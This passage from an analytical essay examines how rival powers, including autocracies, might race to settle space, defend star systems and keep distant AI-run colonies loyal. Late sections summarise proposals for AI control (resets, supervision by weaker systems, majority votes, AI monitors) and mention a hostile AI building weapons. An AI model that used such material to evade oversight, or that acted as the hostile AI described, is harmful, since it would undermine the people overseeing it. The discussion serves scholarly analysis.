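where c is the speed of light. Suppose the powers have 60 and 40 units of matter, and each builds the same fleet, weighing 20 units. The richer one uses a third of its matter for craft and reaches 94% of light speed. The poorer one uses half and reaches 87%. The richer power gets to every destination first, so 60% of the resources wins 100% of the sites. In the contest formula, no finite exponent is high enough to produce that result.

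The poorer power could send half as many craft, which would travel at 97% of light speed and reach their targets first. But if the richer power knew which targets its rival had chosen, it could send faster craft there too, so the poorer one would do better to choose its targets at random and keep them secret. Sandberg also suggests that a weaker group might gain from launching early and in secret. A closed autocracy would probably find this easier than a democracy, though its craft would still have to be fast enough to avoid being overtaken.

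Once everyone's craft are as fast as physics allows, the richer side can no longer use extra energy to go faster. Chance then helps decide whose craft survive and arrive first. Sandberg compares the probes to lottery tickets, with odds that depend on each side's resources. Powers that launched at the same time would then get shares roughly proportional to their resources.

A short head start might not change those proportions much. If the speeds of supposedly identical craft varied by one part in ten million, their arrival times after a billion light years would vary by about 100 years. A ten-year lead would be useful over shorter distances, but at the most distant galaxies this variation would often outweigh it. A leader whose craft held their speed a thousand times more precisely would keep its advantage.

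Starting with a shorter trip can also help a group reach a distant target sooner. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources launches straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. Its weaker rival could reach only 55% of light speed on a direct trip and would take 361 years. If the rival first settles nearby stars and uses their resources to launch faster craft, it can arrive after 214 years. It needs at least seven years to gather resources, but if it takes more than 40, it arrives too late. Sandberg calls leaving the nearby stars to the rival a major strategic mistake by the stronger group, which could have taken them itself. Still, an autocracy with a fifth of the resources might benefit if the leading group rushed to reach distant galaxies.

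### Stops, gaps and failures

The overtaking formula treats each journey as a single uninterrupted flight. If probes stop to replicate, the speed of the frontier also depends on how long they spend building, so a rival with slower craft can advance faster if it replicates more quickly. With hops of 100 light years, a leader whose craft travel at 52% of light speed and spend 100 years at each stop advances at 34% of light speed on average. A rival whose craft travel at 50% but spend only ten years at each stop advances at 48%.

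A rival could also overtake the leader by not stopping at stars along the way. A leader following Barlow's plan would fall 1,000 years behind a non-stop craft at each star. A rival that launched ten years late but flew straight to the far side of the Milky Way at the same speed would pass the leader at the first stop. Holding the stars in between would probably not help the leader, because, as Wiley points out, one probe can't easily chase another through space.

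Faster craft are also harder to stop. By Sandberg's figures, even a craft with a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, needs a launch mass 3.7 times its payload to stop from 87% of light speed, and about 20 times to stop from 99.5%. A rival that saved mass by carrying no braking rocket would fly past the sites it reached first, unless the expansion of space or something else outside the craft slowed it down.

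The expansion of space can also keep the leader from reaching the farthest galaxies. Sandberg reports calculations by Stuart Armstrong in which craft that start at half of light speed and coast can travel no more than about 4 billion light years. If they stop every billion years to regain their speed, they can travel 7.5 billion and reach more than six times the volume. If the leader's craft only coasted and its settlements launched no further craft, a late rival that made these stops could claim over four fifths of the volume within its reach without competition.

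The leader might also leave gaps. Wiley considers a chase in which faulty probes attack the rest of their fleet. They can't catch the probes heading away on the other side, but they can block the region behind themselves, leaving a "shadow" that the fleet doesn't reach. A rival might similarly use a gap in the leader's expansion. If the leader sent nothing towards a tenth of the sky, a rival that went there first could take a cone containing about a tenth of everything within reach. The leader's settlements could enter the cone only from the sides, and at equal speeds they would usually arrive after the rival.

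Dust could keep the leader from reaching some galaxies even if it sent probes to all of them. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about one probe in 31 would survive the trip to the farthest galaxies. If the leader sent 31 probes to each of these, it would by chance lose every probe sent to about 36% of them. A rival that sent the same number later would reach roughly two thirds of the galaxies the leader had missed, or 23% of the farthest galaxies. The leader could reduce its misses to about 5% by sending three times as many probes, so a head start works best for a power that can also launch many spares.

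### Speed against delay

*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) models many civilisations spreading through the universe at once. They appear at random places and times and expand in all directions until they meet, and none takes territory that another has already filled.

In Olson's baseline scenario, a very early civilisation can expect several hundred times as much volume as one that starts today. Civilisations in this scenario expand at half the speed of light and begin full use of the matter in a place 100 million years after their first probe arrives. At present, about one new civilisation appears per billion years in every 10²⁹ cubic light years of unfilled space. A civilisation's strategy also includes how fast it converts matter into radiation once full use begins, and the setting includes the fraction of matter that civilisations can use.

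Speed matters so much because the volume a civilisation can occupy grows with the cube of its speed. Olson compares a kind of civilisation that expands at 50% of light speed with one that expands at 1% but appears 100,000 times as often. Multiplying the rate of appearance by the cube of the speed gives the fast kind slightly more total territory, before allowing for its longer delay.

Another scenario compares a strategy that expands at 50% of light speed and takes 10 million years to fill new territory with one that expands at 52% and takes 100 million. The faster strategy gains more space for civilisations that start early, but the shorter delay is better for those that start late, because neighbours block them before extra speed could make up for a longer delay. The overtaking formula gives a similar answer. The faster strategy needs about 1.2 billion light years to make up its 90-million-year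 handicap, and a late starter seldom has that much room. Olson also finds that the advantage of an early start declines more quickly for strategies with a long delay.

Olson's model describes separate civilisations that each begin with empty space around them. If one started ten years after its neighbour and both expanded at the same speed, the boundary between them would move by less than five light years, so the later one would lose almost nothing. Two powers from Earth would start in the same place, so the one that launched ten years late would begin inside its rival's bubble. If both spread from star to star at the same speed and left no gaps, the later one would get nothing.

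Olson's geometry becomes more relevant when the craft reach other galaxies. Suppose the leader's probe lands on one side of a galaxy, and the rival's lands ten years later on the other side, 50,000 light years away. The leader's machines may have settled a few nearby stars by then, but the rest of the galaxy is empty. If both powers spread at the same speed, the rival still gets nearly half. The shares would depend on how many landing sites each power had and how well it had spaced them. A power with two thirds as many probes might get close to two thirds as much territory.

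A ten-year head start to another galaxy is therefore decisive only if the leader's first arrivals can keep later arrivals out of the whole galaxy. Models of settlement races mostly assume that whoever reaches a site keeps it. Sandberg argues that the owner could destroy the site's resources before an invader could use them. That threat might protect a star the owner has settled, but a robot that controls only a few asteroids can hardly threaten to destroy 100 billion stars it has never visited.

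### What competition at the frontier selects for

If many colonies compete to settle new places, their behaviour may come to depend less on what the first settlers wanted and more on what keeps a colony ahead. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that colonies make their own decisions, differ in what they value, and can't enforce property rights over places nobody has reached. In his model, the first colony to land gets the site, and after enough generations the leading colonies are those that move outward at the highest speed they can sustain.

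At the leading edge, a colony sends out many craft, but on average only one survives to settle a new site. If any strategy regularly left more survivors, its users could trade some of them for speed and pull ahead. Durable craft are therefore extremely valuable. With a constant risk of loss per light year, a trillion ordinary craft are worth only as much as a million that are twice as durable. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched.

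This kind of selection could put an autocracy at a disadvantage if it insisted on central control. If each colony waited for permission from the previous one, 100 light years back, each stop would take at least 200 years longer. For the rival above, with craft at half of light speed and ten-year stops, the frontier would slow from 48% of light speed to 24%. The regime would do better to send its instructions with the probes. The probes could expand as fast as possible until there was nowhere left to go, and only then start building whatever the ruler wanted. The instructions would add almost nothing to the weight of a craft, so a regime that could make its machines keep following them would barely slow down.

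Evolution also needs generations, and Barlow's probes would go through about 1,000 to cross the Milky Way. That might be enough for selection to act unless the machines copied their instructions very faithfully. Direct launches to other galaxies involve far fewer generations. Sandberg also finds that even a very fast expansion need use only a small part of the resources it reaches, so a race need not consume much of what the winner gains. But he warns that settlers will be too far apart to enforce new rules later, and that bad rules at the start could lead to great waste.

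A late power might still profit from what the first wave of colonization left behind. Hanson allows for later, slower waves that settle places too unproductive to interest the first. In his model, a fast frontier may ignore most starlight and much of the matter in stars, because neither yields a quick enough return. A later wave from the same starting point at less than 79% of the first one's speed would cover less than half the volume, but it might find a lot of unused resources there.

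Hanson's model also suggests that leaving home too soon can be a mistake. If the risk of losing craft in flight is constant, colonies at the leading edge don't launch until their local growth starts to slow. The same may apply to the first launch from the solar system. A power whose industry is still doubling every year could launch twice as many craft by waiting another year.

All this assumes that nobody coordinates the settlers. Hanson (2008) argues that the settlers' behaviour will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Two powers that agreed on speeds and territories before launching could avoid much of the waste.

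### Other civilisations

Aliens could limit how much Earth's powers have to divide. In Olson's baseline, a civilisation that starts expanding today ends up with 0.31 billion billion billion cubic light years on average, whereas light leaving today would eventually reach about 20,000 billion billion billion. The baseline assumes expansion at half of light speed, which explains a factor of about eight in this gap. Neighbouring civilisations explain most of the rest. Olson chose the baseline for convenience and doesn't present it as the most likely case. Sandberg notes that if expanding civilisations are rare enough, the nearest ones will be too far away ever to meet us.

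Aliens holding distant territory would usually leave less for every power on Earth without changing how those powers split the rest. The split would change if one power had started sooner and another had faster craft. For example, if the faster craft needed a billion light years to catch up, but aliens already held everything beyond half a billion light years, the power that started sooner would keep its lead.

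## Whether distant settlements could be defended and kept loyal

The first of Earth's powers to reach a star will keep it only if it can defend it against later arrivals and if its settlers, whether people or machines, stay loyal. These conditions conflict, because if rivals can't seize a star, its own government can't easily retake it after a rebellion.

### What helps the defender

Defence-dominance is a condition in which holding territory costs much less than seizing it. Distance is the main reason to expect it between stars. An attacker ten light years away sees its target as it was ten years ago, and even a laser beam needs another ten years to get there. In a reply to Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), the researcher Lukas Finnveden passes on an argument that builds on this delay. Destroying something so far away means concentrating a lot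 of energy on a tiny spot, so the defender can spoil the attacker's aim by moving unpredictably. Ignoring the star's gravity,

distance moved = ½ × acceleration × time²

A habitat that accelerates at a billionth of Earth's gravity for 20 years moves two million kilometres, five times the distance to the Moon. A swarm of solar collectors, unlike a planet, can dodge shots this way, and if one collector is hit, the others keep working.

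The defender can also draw on a star's energy and the material of whole planets, while an invader has to carry its equipment or build it on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg's fission craft, for example, would land only a 30-gram replicator.

Defenders could also exploit the fragility of fast craft. Stone's *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* suggests surrounding star systems with debris fields to destroy anything that approaches near light speed. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of a billionth of a gram is enough to destroy a craft. Spreading ten such grains over every square centimetre of a sphere the size of Earth's orbit would take about 28 trillion tonnes of dust, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the mass of the asteroid belt. A projectile one square centimetre across would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing every grain. However, the defender would have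 to keep replacing the dust, and an attacker could armour its projectiles or send decoys ahead to clear a path.

Fear of retaliation might also protect a settlement. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with aliens?*, applies the logic of nuclear deterrence to war between star systems, including war between colonies and their home worlds. An attacker escapes punishment only if it finds every important target, hits them all hard enough, permanently destroys the victim's ability to strike back, and faces no third party that decides to punish it. The chance of retaliation is therefore

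1 − (P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄)

where each P is the attacker's chance of meeting one of those conditions. If each is 95%, the attacker still has a 19% chance of suffering retaliation, and at 90% the figure is 34%.

The more settlements a power has, the harder it is for an attacker to destroy them all. An attacker with an independent 95% chance of eliminating each of a rival's 100 settlements has only a 0.6% chance of eliminating every one, and the survivors could rebuild. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years, not the little more than 700 that Korhonen estimates. That is still very short compared with the life of a star, and self-replicating machines would need far less time.

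### What helps the attacker

Any craft that can cross between stars in a reasonable time is also a weapon. By Korhonen's figures, a one-tonne object moving at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. Armstrong and Sandberg's 35-tonne fission craft would hit with about 18 times the arsenal's energy if it didn't brake.

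The victim might get little warning. If it sees the launch, it has

warning time = distance / projectile speed − distance / light speed

A target that sees a projectile launched from ten light years away has ten years' warning if the projectile travels at half of light speed, but only 37 days if it travels at 99%. Missing the launch leaves much less time. Korhonen calculates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a large probe approaching at 12% of light speed only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

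An attacker can also concentrate its forces. A power with 60 stars could send weapons from all of them against a single star of a rival that has 40. If the nearest friendly settlement were ten light years away, news of the attack would take ten years to reach it, and help would take at least another ten to arrive.

An attack could be worthwhile even if it used a lot of resources. Suppose that capturing a star takes the whole output of ten stars for a century. The captured star would produce that much in 1,000 years and might then shine for billions more. Defenders therefore have to make attacks fail, because a patient regime won't be deterred by the resources they require.

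The defender's threat to destroy whatever the attacker wants, which Sandberg describes, also has limits. An attacker that wants the star can accept losing the factories and habitats around it. For the threat to work, the defender would need the ability to ruin the star itself or scatter the planets' material, which is much harder than blowing up its own buildings.

In 2025 Stone thought that attackers would eventually win any contest over a settlement, but said that most people who had discussed it with Stone disagreed. Stone could not imagine a defence against a self-replicating probe that studied a settlement's defences and redesigned itself to beat them. The later *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* predicts that physics will favour the defender, though it is hard to say by how much. Finnveden's best guess is also that defence dominates. The case for defence is strongest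 for a mature settlement spread around its star. Ten years after landing, a few robots on an asteroid could not scatter very far or build much of a shield, so a rival that arrived soon after them might still take the system.

### How strong defence could freeze the first division

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers what would happen if defence stayed dominant forever. Castles and trenches once gave defenders an advantage, but attackers eventually found ways to overcome both. If the powers reached technological maturity, the point at which they had discovered every important technology, no new weapon would end the defenders' advantage. Territory would then stop changing hands through conquest, even if no single power ruled everyone.

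MacAskill thinks the first division of star systems could plausibly have a lasting effect on who holds power. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely. Some might sell or give systems away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Under a "finders keepers" rule, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would hold that power for good. An auction would do the same for whoever was richest. Even a carefully designed allocation might rest on a moral mistake that nobody could later correct by force.

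Defence-dominance would therefore preserve the shares that existed when settlement ended, whether equal or unequal. If an autocracy had 90% of the star systems by then, its rivals could not win them back. An autocracy with 17% could not conquer more, but nobody could liberate the people living there either. MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest during an intelligence explosion, so he does not predict that the frozen shares would be close to today's.

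The freeze also covers only resources that somebody already holds. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, warns that a hostile AI could use unclaimed material to build a decisive weapon, such as a laser with a beam wider than the Earth. It concludes that defenders must control enough resources to beat anything an enemy could make from the rest. One reader replied that such a large, thin structure would be easy to wreck with a projectile, at least until the enemy had far more energy than Earth. Any treaty that holds most of space in reserve faces a similar risk, because a power that secretly used the reserve could outgrow everyone who obeyed the rules.

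### A weapon that one settlement could use against all

Even excellent local defences would not stop some imaginable weapons. Stone argued in a 2025 essay that settling the galaxy could doom it, because any one of millions of settlements might start a catastrophe that spreads everywhere. Such a catastrophe could involve hostile self-replicating machines or strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact. The worst possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and if a region dropped to a lower one, the change would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

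Stone's argument depends on the number of independent settlements. In a comment on the essay, Toby Ord illustrated this with a simple model in which each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so humanity ends only if every planet destroys itself in the same century or one planet destroys everyone.

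| Settled planets | Chance per century that all fail separately | Chance per century that one destroys all | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 million | Practically zero | 63% | 63% |

Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but they show how spreading out can reduce the danger at first and then increase it.

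No one knows whether any such weapon is possible. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay, and 20 answered. On average, they gave a 46% chance that the vacuum could decay at all and, if it could, a 19% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger the decay. Eleven put the second figure at zero, some reasoning that the extreme heat of the early universe would already have triggered it. Five put it at 90% or more, on the grounds that advanced technology could do anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden rejects that reasoning because physicists can describe a black hole heavier than all the matter in the observable universe, but nobody could ever make one.

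*Destroying the universe*, a later analysis, puts the chance that an advanced civilisation could deliberately trigger vacuum decay at about 25%. One route would need less than a kilojoule of energy, but it would require forcing a large number of Higgs particles into an exact pattern in a tiny space, and no known method comes close to doing this. It also finds that some galaxies at the edge of settlement could survive if the settlers travelled so close to light speed that the destruction never caught up.

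Several replies to Stone's essay were more optimistic about prevention. Finnveden and another commenter suggested sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from building such weapons. A third argued that a civilisation capable of interstellar travel would already have a superintelligence governing everything it settled. That may be right for a single civilisation, but two rival powers might each have a superintelligence, and either might refuse to let the other's into its territory.

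### Leaving an autocracy sovereign in its own region

If defence dominates and no universal weapon exists, a treaty can safely leave an autocracy alone in its region. The other powers don't need to trust it, because it can't conquer them. But they also can't enforce rules about how it treats its people. A coalition that discovered mass torture 1,000 light years inside the border could protest but not intervene. The signatories would have to build any ban on torture into the settlement machines before launch, when they could still inspect them.

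If a universal weapon does exist, full sovereignty is too dangerous, because a regime with one star could threaten as many people as a regime with a billion galaxies. Using the weapon would also kill the regime that used it. That might deter a ruler who wanted to live, but it would not deter a suicidal fanatic or prevent an accident in a careless laboratory. Every power would therefore want inspectors in every other power's territory, and the inspectors would have to arrive with the first settlers.

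Ord has long thought that humanity should bind all its settlements to a common constitution that bans attacks and preparing advanced weapons. He also suggests making most settlements incapable of causing a universal disaster. They might only collect energy, for example, or house people in virtual worlds from which they couldn't affect anything outside. An autocracy could accept limits like these and still impose its own laws and beliefs.

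Stone's later essay considers a stricter rule, which caps each actor's resources below the amount a universal weapon requires and gives an enforcer more than anyone else. A low cap would rule out an autocracy with billions of galaxies, unless the autocracy ran the enforcer. Stone worries that such a powerful enforcer could become corrupt or cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

### Ruling by messages

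An autocracy would have to govern its own settlements across the same distances. An order from Earth takes more than four years to reach the nearest star, up to about 75,000 years to reach the far side of the Milky Way, and 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy. Confirmation that anyone obeyed takes just as long to return.

If a ruler can control only settlements that can answer an order within 1,000 years, those settlements must lie within 500 light years. Scaling up Barlow's star count gives about 1.9 million stars within that distance, or one in 50,000 of those in the Milky Way. Under this limit, no power could hold a significant share of the universe by giving orders.

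A state's legal authority extends much further into space than its practical control. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) finds that the Outer Space Treaty's rules on jurisdiction and supervision would also apply around other stars, but nobody knows how a state could continuously supervise a private mission from light-years away.

### Sending the regime's goals with the settlers

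A ruler who can't send timely orders to a distant settlement could send an AI designed to pursue the ruler's goals. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It doesn't predict that anyone will build them.

The institution would begin by storing its goals as a complete AI mind, or perhaps a digital copy of a human one. That mind could judge new cases itself, whereas later readers of a written constitution have to argue about cases its writers never imagined. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Digital error correction would preserve the mind exactly, and copies in many places would protect it against accidents.

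The AI systems that do the daily work are harder to keep stable, because they must learn, and learning might change their goals. For an important or unfamiliar decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, brief them in different ways and have them debate the answer. It could frequently reset the systems that do routine work. Less experienced systems could supervise those that need long experience, testing them repeatedly and blocking any catastrophic action.

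Majority votes would protect against random changes in individual systems. If each of five systems had an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong only about once in 100,000 decisions. Voting would not help if all five shared the same flaw. As a last resort, the institution could keep its systems from considering any question that tended to change their goals, even if this meant halting progress in philosophy.

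Each settlement could carry the regime's goals with it and act on them until further instructions arrived. MacAskill imagines small craft delivering an AGI and tiny robots, which would then build an industrial base and a radio telescope to receive those instructions.

*AGI and Lock-in* makes its strongest claims about an institution that dominates the world or has the support of most of its economic and military power. A regional autocracy would have neither, but MacAskill notes that a single country could use the same methods internally, and the result could last indefinitely if the country kept a stable share of world power. In space, defence-dominance could keep that share stable. All this requires a reliable way to give AI the intended goals, which nobody yet has. The essay suggests that enough time and effort would probably produce one.

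### Why colonies might drift or secede

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues against colonising space in *Dark Skies* (2020), expects colonies to escape their founders' control. As Stone recalls the argument, Deudney considers a self-sustaining colony on Mars the point of no return, because its culture would diverge from Earth's and Earth could no longer control it. Radio messages reach Mars within about 20 minutes, so on this view even a colony that close could become independent if it could survive alone. Korhonen similarly expects colonies around other stars to decide for themselves whether to go to war, even against their relatives.

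Deudney's argument applies most clearly to human settlers, who raise children with ideas of their own. Machines with identical goals might behave alike everywhere, as Stone's later essay acknowledges. But very small failure rates add up over cosmic time. If p is each colony's chance of breaking away in a century, and breakaways are independent and permanent, then after n centuries

fraction still loyal = (1 − p)ⁿ

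If each colony had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming disloyal each century, 37% would still be loyal after 100 million years, but only 0.005% after a billion. To keep 90% loyal for a billion years, the regime would have to reduce that chance to about one in 100 million.

A regime could hold its colonies more securely if loyal neighbours could retake any that rebelled. But the defences that protected a colony from foreign powers would also protect it from its own side. If the regime kept its colonies weak to avoid this, a rival could take them. It would therefore have to prevent rebellion mainly from inside each colony, with the resets and votes described above.

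Exact copying could also make colonies disloyal after a coup or reform at home, because colonies that still had the original goals might treat the new rulers as traitors. A regime could avoid this by letting the colonies accept new instructions, but it would then have to stop rivals from forging them. Copies of the dictator might be even less reliable. MacAskill imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Such copies might cooperate in one city, but a copy around another star who wanted power for himself would have no reason to defer to the Stalin on Earth.

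Competition could also undermine strict stability. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that an institution that stopped technological progress too early might be less able to survive. A regime with rivals would face this problem sooner, because colonies that refused to learn anything unsettling might fall behind colonies that were willing to. Hanson's argument about the frontier suggests that colonies might also claim more of the new territory if they ignored the regime's wishes in order to expand faster.

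### Whether a breakaway colony counts

A colony that stops acting on the regime's goals no longer adds to the regime's share of cosmic resources. The regime might still have legal jurisdiction over the original craft and might show the colony as national territory on its maps, but neither would let it use the colony's star.

A colony that never hears from home but faithfully does what the regime built it to do is harder to classify. It is independent in the ordinary political sense, because the ruler can't redirect its resources. But it spends them as the ruler intended, which is the only kind of control anyone could have over another galaxy. An autocracy could hold billions of galaxies if this kind of loyalty counts as control. If control requires the power to change an order and see the result, no government could ever hold more than a tiny fraction of the reachable universe.

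Some colonies might reject the founding ruler but remain dictatorships, so little might change for the people living there except who rules them. The original autocracy would lose the colonies' resources, but the total resources under autocratic rule would stay the same.
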